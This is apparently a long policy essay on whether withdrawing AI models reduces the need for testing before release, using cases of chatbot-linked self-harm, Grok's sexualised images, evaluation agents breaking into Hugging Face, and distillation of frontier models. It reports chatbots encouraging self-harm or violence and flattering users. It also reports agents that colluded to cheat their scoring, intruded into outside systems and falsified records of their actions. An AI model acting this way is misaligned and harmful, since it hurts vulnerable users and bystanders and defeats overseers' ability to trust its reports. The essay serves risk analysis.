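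In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used an AI model to label 391,562 messages, then checked by hand every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

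The replies to violent thoughts were worse. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% in others. Even the lower figure is alarming, but the participants came forward because they had had bad experiences, so the study can't show how often chatbots respond this way to other users.

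About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, and 12% were with its successor, GPT-5. Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare the two, but they also found flattery and delusions in the GPT-5 chats. Replacing a model may also distress people who are already deluded about it. Many participants feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and these fears seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers. One man wanted to kill a company's staff because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend.

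Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Danish researchers searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including delusions in 11 and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the true numbers are probably higher. The researchers stress that their study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm.

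Causation is hard to establish even for a single patient. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose drug use caused a manic episode. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but nobody can know how he would have fared without it.

The research therefore gives good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to vulnerable people, but the claim that a chatbot caused a particular death remains an allegation. Someone with a delusion may recover with treatment, but if a chatbot did cause a suicide, even a prompt rollback can protect only other users.

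### Images that Grok had already made

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

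Estimates of the damage depend on what the researchers counted. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and concluded that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65% of the total, or about 3 million, were sexualised, but it also counted images of men and children. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate sample of 20,000, mostly from the last week of December.

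The Center's 3 million figure counts swimwear as sexualised. The Center also did not look at users' prompts, so some of the images may have come from text alone and show nobody real, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. But even the New York Times' lower estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them that Grok had made about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few such images, chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, but the total would still be at least 18,000.

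X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January, or 9 January according to Engadget, it limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped the Grok account from undressing real people. Neither step covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and continued it after welcoming the second restriction.

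The restrictions did not remove images that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X. If the same share of the estimated 23,000 such images remained, about 6,700 were still there. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. People could also have saved copies, which X cannot delete.

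This case was unusually easy to clean up in one respect, because Musk's companies controlled both the model and the website where the images appeared, and could have searched for the images and deleted them. A developer whose customers post images on other companies' websites would have to ask each of those companies to remove them. Victims also need help from the police, who rely on reports from the developer. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has said that over 90% of xAI's reports are useless because they lack key information.

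The fix was incomplete even for new images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem continued. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation, explains that users had learned to describe scenes indirectly. Some images disappeared only after Wired asked about them.

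In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The company replied that it had "acted promptly" and that the people responsible had worked hard to get around its protections. That reply is hard to reconcile with early January, when users needed only a photograph and a short, plain request.

X blocked most requests to undress real people on its site within two weeks of the surge, so xAI could have done the same work before launch. On the New York Times' estimate, acting one day sooner would have spared women about 200,000 images, and acting before launch would have prevented nearly all of the images. InternetUA reports that Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI may have broken the law by not building in adequate protections "from the start". The European Union has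 gone further and banned AI tools for undressing people. The ban took effect in the first week of December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation involving tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

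OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. On 11 July, they gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

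Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. Fortune (2026) reports that a second company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had also gained access to its systems.

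Most of this harm was repairable, but OpenAI could not repair it by switching off its agents. Many had already stopped by the morning of 12 July, when their runs ended. Hugging Face still had to find out what they had touched, and anyone holding a stolen key could have used it until Hugging Face replaced it. Reading private data is harder to undo, because the owner can't make the data secret again.

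A victim also needs reliable records to know what to repair. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and had succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. The falsification they saw was small in scale. Hugging Face could work from its own log of more than 17,000 events, but a smaller victim might not have such a log.

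The attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late. The rule might never have applied to the model that mainly drove the incident, which OpenAI says was an internal research prototype "not intended for release". The precautions that might have prevented the break-in, such as proper isolation and live monitoring, had to be in place before the evaluation started.

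### Why nobody can take back an answer

Dangerous knowledge remains useful after the model is gone, unlike a stolen key, which stops working once its owner replaces it. If a model gives someone a working method for making a biological weapon, the developer can close that person's account and delete its own record of the conversation, but the person can still remember the method, write it down or pass it on. The imaginary company in the airborne rabies scenario still faces this problem after it shuts down its model.

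An answer is sufficient if the person who has it can finish the project without more help from the model. Until an attacker has such an answer, withdrawing the model can still help. The group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket software came back with more questions when a launch failed, and many weapons projects probably go through a similar series of failures. If the developer withdraws the model halfway through, the attackers may get stuck. But the developer has to notice the project first, and the attackers may switch to another model.

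The attacker also needs to succeed only once. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one attempt in 10,000, and someone makes 5,000 independent attempts with different wordings. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. If the developer notices the success an hour later and withdraws the model, nobody else can get the answer from it, but the attacker still has the answer and can use it.

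How serious this is depends on how much models add to what people could find or do anyway, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In April 2025, researchers led by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. It covers troubleshooting knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

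The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers did the same with new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

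Laboratory work is harder than planning, however. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether this was due to chance.

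These results are consistent if the models of 2025 were much better at supplying knowledge than manual skill. In that case, a novice with a dangerous answer would usually have failed in the laboratory, but a trained biologist who lacked one piece of information might have succeeded. Models have also improved a great deal since that trial, so its reassuring result is a weak basis for releasing a model in late 2026 with fewer safeguards.

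### Do other products leave lasting harm too?

Most products cause some irreversible harm. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and governments still allow people to buy cars. A rule against releasing anything that causes irreversible harm would block almost everything, including chatbots that help psychiatric patients understand their symptoms. So irreversible harm alone is not a reason to keep a model off the market.

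But this reply defends releasing the model, whereas the argument for lighter precaution is about how carefully the developer should prepare first. Regulators require cars to meet crash standards before sale even though manufacturers can recall faulty ones, and Merck had to run clinical trials of Vioxx before selling it even though it could later withdraw the drug. These demanding requirements exist largely because a recall doesn't help people who have already died.

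The comparison also works less well for people who never chose the product. A driver accepts some risk in exchange for getting to work. The women in Grok's images had accepted no such risk, and Hugging Face wasn't taking part in OpenAI's evaluation. Other products also harm bystanders, as when a car hits a pedestrian, but the law generally imposes safety standards and liability on their manufacturers. Being able to stop selling a product does not exempt a manufacturer from either.

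The speed of deployment also matters. Faulty cars reach the roads gradually, and the manufacturer can halt production after the first few crashes. A change to a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, and Grok made millions of sexualised images before X imposed its first restriction. Rollback is just as fast, which partly compensates, but only after someone decides to use it.

### Compensable, permanent and catastrophic harm

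Residual harm is compensable if money or work can put the victim back roughly where they were. The cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's machines is an example. A developer can reasonably do less testing for faults that cause this kind of harm, as long as it can pay for the damage and the victims can prove their claims. Proving them can be hard, as the chatbot lawsuits show.

Other harm is permanent but limited. Nobody can bring back a person who has died, or be sure of deleting every copy of an image, although courts can award money. In May 2026, according to InternetUA, SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. Even if all of it went to the people in the estimated 3 million sexualised images, they would receive about $177 per image. Few people would accept that sum in advance for such a picture of themselves or their child.

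Limited harm usually happens to one victim at a time, so rollback still has considerable value in protecting everyone who would have been harmed later. Only precautions before release, such as blocking requests to undress people in photographs, can protect the first victims.

For the purposes of rollback, a harm is catastrophic when a single event does so much damage that preventing a second one is little consolation. A pandemic started with a model's help would keep spreading after the model was shut down. Compensation would fail too, because the losses would far exceed what any company could pay.

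Rollback can reduce this risk only if a warning comes before the disaster. Suppose a model carries a 0.1% chance each month of leading to a catastrophe. If an early incident prompts the developer to withdraw the model after three months, the total risk is about 0.3%. Without a warning, the developer has no reason to withdraw it, and the risk over two years is about 2.4%. Publishing the weights would carry the same two-year risk if the monthly risk were equal. In practice, an API-served model's monthly risk should be lower, because the developer can keep its classifiers running and ban suspicious users. Those protections reduce the risk only if they work before the model first gives someone an answer sufficient to enable a catastrophe.

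## Can a withdrawn model survive in copies made through its API?

A developer's customers can save a model's answers, and another company can train its own model on them. If the developer later withdraws the original, the other company's model keeps what it has learned. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of copying models in this way on a very large scale. Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's ability is transferred to the copy.

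### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. The distiller chooses prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as 100,000 programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and saves the good answers, which for programming it can often identify automatically by running the code. It then trains the student to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. If the prompts are varied enough, the student also gets better at tasks outside the set.

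A distiller can also use the teacher to grade the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. The teacher then only has to recognise a good answer, not write one. DeepSeek gave Claude grading tasks of this kind, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Distillation is a standard method, and the large AI companies use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. They object to competitors distilling those models secretly, through fake accounts and against the terms of service.

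### What a student loses when it sees only text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) traces distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose student learned from these probabilities as well as from correct answers. They first softened the probabilities with a "temperature" T:

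p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "Take this tablet with" and gives "food" 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. At a temperature of 2, these become 54%, 32% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the student now gets a stronger signal that "milk" is a sensible answer too. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = (1 − α) × H(y, q(1)) + α × T² × H(p(T), q(T))

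q stands for the student's probabilities, y is the correct answer, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal from softened probabilities.

An outsider usually gets text from an API and few or none of the probabilities behind it. The distiller therefore has to use a simpler loss, where x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's saved answer:

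loss = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If the teacher happened to write "food", the student learns to write "food", and this answer tells it nothing about "water" or "milk".

In principle, a distiller could recover the missing information by collecting enough samples, because the text-only loss then averages out to the cross-entropy with the teacher's ordinary probabilities. But rare choices take many requests to appear. A distiller that asked the tablet question 20 times would still have a 36% chance of never seeing "milk". In a long answer, almost every passage is new, so at most points the distiller sees only one of the teacher's possible choices.

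Losing the teacher's reasoning may matter more. Current models reason at length about hard problems before answering, and the commercial versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini show users only a summary of that reasoning. A student model trained on a correct answer to a hard problem still has to learn how to reach it.

### How well imitation works

A student can improve a lot from little data if the teacher's reasoning is visible. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the student went from 8 correct answers to 15. It had already learned plenty of mathematics from ordinary text, so the examples probably taught it mainly to work through problems step by step.

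In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a weaker student, Llama-3.2-3B, on text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which summarised their reasoning. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Some of that gain probably came just from learning how to set out an answer, since a score near zero suggests that the untrained student hardly attempted the task.

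On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the student's score rose from 1% to 12–16%. Training on the questions and their correct answers, without a teacher, raised it to 11%. Imitating the commercial models, which were among the best systems available, therefore added only one to five percentage points.

A serious competitor, however, would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning usually improved accuracy more than distillation did, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Distillation increased the number of problems a student model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helped it solve them on the first attempt. They tested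 the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

This result makes distillation more worrying in one way, because even imperfect copies of a teacher's reasoning can give a student a useful start. It is also reassuring, since much of the finished model's ability then comes from training that the distiller does itself and could have done without the teacher, though with worse results.

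### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accused used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

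In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns, most of them much larger.

| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
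| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The counts cover different periods and include only what one company detected, so some of the increase may come from better detection. Not every exchange became training data, since Z.AI used most of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected.

The distillers also changed their methods. Anthropic had recognised the earlier campaigns partly because nearly identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. By the summer, Moonshot was passing its customers' requests to Claude, presenting the replies as Kimi's and saving some of them for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some of its customers. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought recorded conversations from data vendors.

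In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) regards distillers buying real customers' conversations with a model as a harder problem than direct attacks. The distiller never has to contact the model being copied, so that model's developer has no suspicious account to ban. Real customers also ask varied questions, which makes their requests harder to distinguish from normal use.

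### The American accusations and the replies

The US government took up the companies' complaints. In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and said Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

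Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have mixed in sources for later DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Anthropic's records support the general accusation, but these errors make the advisory weak evidence of what was used to train any particular model.

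None of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek's researchers had rejected similar allegations about R1 in 2025. China's government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's September article.

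In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who boasted that the company had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", the time between Fable's return on 1 July and K3's launch. Other AI experts called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

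### How much did copying contribute to Kimi K3?

Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first available, but his point about timing is mostly sound. Moonshot could not have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in the roughly 17 days when it could have accessed Fable. But it could have added a late round of training on Fable's answers, because that stage uses much less data and computing power.

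In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who researches the training of open models, doubts that even this had much effect. He says developers use distillation mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning, with about a million prompts. The long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning that follows produces a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to teach K3. He also thinks the strongest models cost too much to use as graders throughout reinforcement learning.

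In *On Kimi K3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, contributed to K3 but is "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He notes that K3's overall score fits the existing trend for Chinese models.

Anthropic's account also doesn't fully match the agencies' claim about Fable. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but says the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources.

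According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot's K3 generally beats Claude Opus 4.8 but falls behind Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Moonshot published. If Moonshot did learn mainly from Opus, it must also have made considerable progress of its own to surpass Opus.

The way some AI companies use computing power also suggests that copying doesn't give them everything they need. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if copying were enough.

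*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the Washington research group SCSP, states that "convergence does not establish causation." Comparing the scores of American and Chinese models can't separate copied ability from ability that Chinese engineers developed. That would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the distillers are in a position to do.

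On this evidence, the agencies seem to overstate the role of distillation when they call it the core of Chinese AI development. Still, the effort these companies put into it suggests that it matters. Alibaba would not have kept thousands of fake accounts running for months if the answers were useless.

### What a student keeps

A complete copy of a model requires its weights, which someone would have to steal from the computers that store them. Querying the model through its API yields much less. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers copied simple models, such as decision trees and shallow neural networks, with high fidelity through their APIs, but by 2024 they had recovered only part of the weights of commercial language models.

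A distilled student is a different model that has acquired some of the teacher's skills, and it is usually less capable than the teacher. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Moonshot's K3 came closer. SCSP gives it a score of 158, compared with 163 for Fable 5, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between the two models, as Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports.

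A student model keeps much less of the teacher's protection against misuse. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, so training on Fable's answers doesn't reproduce them. The teacher can also refuse dangerous requests, but a distiller has no reason to include those refusals in its training data. Anthropic also can't ban anyone from using Moonshot's model.

The student's developer can add safeguards of its own, but they offer little protection once it publishes the weights.

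Whether a student inherits dangerous abilities depends partly on what the distiller asks for. A student trained on customer-service conversations won't learn much about viruses from them. But Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. General reasoning is useful for almost any task, including harmful ones. The student also needs specialist knowledge, but it may already have learned much of this from ordinary text.

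Faults in the teacher's manner probably transfer more easily than its dangerous abilities, because the faults appear in ordinary answers. Lambert thinks some Chinese models call themselves Claude because they have learned from Claude's text. A student trained on GPT-4o's answers from the last week of April 2025 might have learned to flatter people, and OpenAI's rollback would not have changed that student.

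Publishing the student model can make the copied abilities more permanent than the original. Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5 again, an option Moonshot doesn't have with K3. Morningstar puts the price of equipment suitable for running K3 at $4 million to $6 million per rack, more than most individuals can afford. But other companies can rent out access to K3, and developers can distil it into a smaller model, this time without needing permission.

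### Copying can be faster than withdrawal

Distillation takes time, because the distiller has to collect the teacher's answers, train the student on them and test it. But withdrawing the teacher can stop only the collection. Once the distiller has the answers, it can finish the training without the teacher.

Collection can be very fast. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, enough to collect Lambert's million prompts and answers in about eight hours. Moonshot made 23 million exchanges over three months, or about 250,000 a day, so a million would have taken four days. At Moonshot's rate, collecting the thousand examples Muennighoff and colleagues used would take less than six minutes.

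In June, access to Fable 5 ended less than five hours after the government's order. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could have made about 600,000 more exchanges in that time, and about 9 million in the three days the model was public. These are upper estimates, because a distiller needs accounts that work with the new model, and one programming task may take many exchanges. But a distiller can prepare the prompts beforehand on an older model, and MiniMax showed how quickly it can then switch to the new one.

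Withdrawal would still slow a distiller down. The distiller could no longer use the teacher to grade new answers, or ask it follow-up questions after finding where the student is weak. A student trained on three days of answers would probably be worse than one trained with six months of access to the teacher. A developer that withdraws a model early therefore limits copying, but can't assume that it has prevented it.

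### Do the countermeasures work?

Developers can try to keep distillers out, give them less useful answers, or block the most dangerous subjects for everyone, and Anthropic does all three.

Anthropic tries to keep distillers out by looking for accounts with signs of proxy use, trying to trace them to a particular company and then banning them together. Its systems can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. It uses separate classifiers to look for attempts to extract training data, and blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign.

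Bans hinder distillers but haven't stopped them. Just Security reports that proxy services replaced banned accounts within hours. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic announced new detection systems and stricter account checks in February, and the largest campaigns it has reported came after that. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much larger those campaigns would have been without these measures.

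Stricter identity checks would probably help, but they don't affect conversations that a distiller buys from someone else.

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful to distillers. But Javaheri and colleagues found that, after distillation and reinforcement learning, student models that had learned from reasoning reconstructed from summaries improved about as much as those that had learned from the full reasoning. Distillers have also found ways to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. One company tried more than twelve thousand variations. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added protections to Fable 5.1.

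A developer can also change the answers so that students learn less from them. The three security agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting a teacher model's finished reasoning reduced the performance of students trained on it, including fairly capable ones. But merely telling the teacher to write in an obscure, technical style left students within 3% of their usual accuracy.

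Simple tests make such defences look more effective than they would be against a determined company. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful answers and less to the spoiled ones. Against leading defences, this student was roughly 50% more accurate than one that weighted every answer equally.

Javaheri and colleagues found a similar weakness in antidistillation sampling, a method that changes a teacher's choice of words to make its answers worse training data for students. At the three strengths they tested, it cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder versions performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers. The strongest version still worked, but mainly because it made the teacher's answers so poor. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for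 a company with paying customers.

Altering answers only for suspected distillers spares most customers, but it is worrying for anyone suspected by mistake. A researcher asking for a proof looks much like a distiller asking for one, and would not know that the provider had deliberately made the proof worse. A clear refusal would be safer for the researcher, but it would also alert a real distiller, who could then switch accounts.

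Blocking dangerous subjects for everyone has had the most encouraging result so far. Z.AI tried to collect Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards Anthropic had built against hackers also spoiled the data. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards weaker. This is a single case, described by Anthropic, whose product did well in it, and the safeguards diverted Z.AI's efforts without ending them. Still, a copy can't be trained on answers that the original model never gives. The safeguards were a precaution taken before release, and the argument from rollback would allow a developer to reduce such precautions.

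### How copies change the value of testing

The two-period example can show how much surviving copies matter. When the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe, a perfect test was worth 8 before a permanent release and 4 before a reversible one.

Suppose that after the withdrawal, a student model causes a fraction s of the harm the original would have caused in the second period. The test is then worth 4 + 4s before an API release. That is 6 if the student causes half as much harm as the original would have, and 8 if it causes just as much, the same as before an open-weight release.

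Copies matter more over a longer time because nobody withdraws them. Over ten periods, the test is worth 4 + 36s, where s is the student's harm as a fraction of the original's. Even a student that does a tenth of the original's harm raises the test's value from 4 to 7.6.

Only harm that results from copying counts toward s, so the dispute over K3 matters here. If a student model does 40% of the original's harm but would have done 30% without learning from it, s is 10%. On Lambert's view, s is probably small for most models and is shrinking. It also falls as time passes after the copying, because a competitor that copied an ability in July might have developed it alone by the following February. The ten-period calculation therefore overstates the lasting effect of copying if the periods are long.

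Distillation most weakens the argument for lighter precaution when a model is far ahead of its competitors, has a dangerous ability that its safeguards don't block, and stays public long enough for someone to collect many of its answers. Withdrawing such a model may not end the danger, because other companies' models may already have a weaker version of that ability, with fewer protections.

The argument is stronger when competitors' models already have the same abilities, because a copy then adds little. It is also stronger for many ordinary faults. A student model trained on GPT-4o's outputs might have picked up its flattery, but OpenAI's rollback still gave hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users a better model. Even for dangerous abilities, keeping the weights private has an advantage over publishing them. A distiller needs a capable student model, a lot of computing power and many accounts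 to get part of what an open-weight release would provide at once.

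## How much does releasing to a few users first help?

A developer that can withdraw a model from everyone can also release it in stages, giving access to a small group first and widening the group as evidence comes in. If the model proves faulty, the developer can withdraw it before most people have used it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, recommends starting with selected customers of a hosted model, because the developer can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption.

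Suppose the developer in the two-period example gives the model to only 1% of users in the first period, and this is enough to show whether it is unsafe. The expected loss in that period falls from 5 to 0.05. The second period is still worth 7, so the release is worth 6.95 instead of 2. A perfect test before release would then prevent an expected 0.12 units of harm in the first period, compared with 12 if the model went to all users at once.

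That is a strong reason to test less, but it depends on the small group revealing the fault. Suppose the group exposes an unsafe model with probability q, and the developer releases the model to everyone if the group finds no fault. The plan is then worth 12q − 5.05. For it to do better than a full release that always exposes the fault, q must be above about 59%.

### From staff to the public

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company held back the larger versions because it feared misuse, and used what it learned from the smaller ones to decide what to do next. OpenAI limited the model's power rather than the number of users, and it couldn't recall a version once people had downloaded it.

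Hosting a model first avoids that problem only if the weights stay secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

An API-served model typically goes from the developer's staff to vetted partners, then to a small share of ordinary users, and finally to everyone, although developers often skip a stage. Internal use can do damage, as happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, so a developer needs working isolation and monitoring from the start. Before giving partners access, it should use capability tests to find out what the model could do in the wrong hands, and check that the partners can protect their accounts.

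Partners given early access have little reason to attack a model's safeguards, so a good record among them is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in public. The developer needs separate results from people who tried hard to break them. The decision to expand from a small share of users to everyone should depend on how many people have used the model, for how long, and whether the developer would have noticed a fault. OpenAI began monitoring GPT-4o's April update only after every user had it, so all of them were exposed to any faults while the company looked for them.

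### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose a service has 500 million users, and its developer gives a new model to 1% of them, or 5 million people. If a fault affects one user in 10 million, the developer should expect half a case in this group. The chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^5,000,000, or about 39%. The trial will probably show no cases, and a full release would cause about 50.

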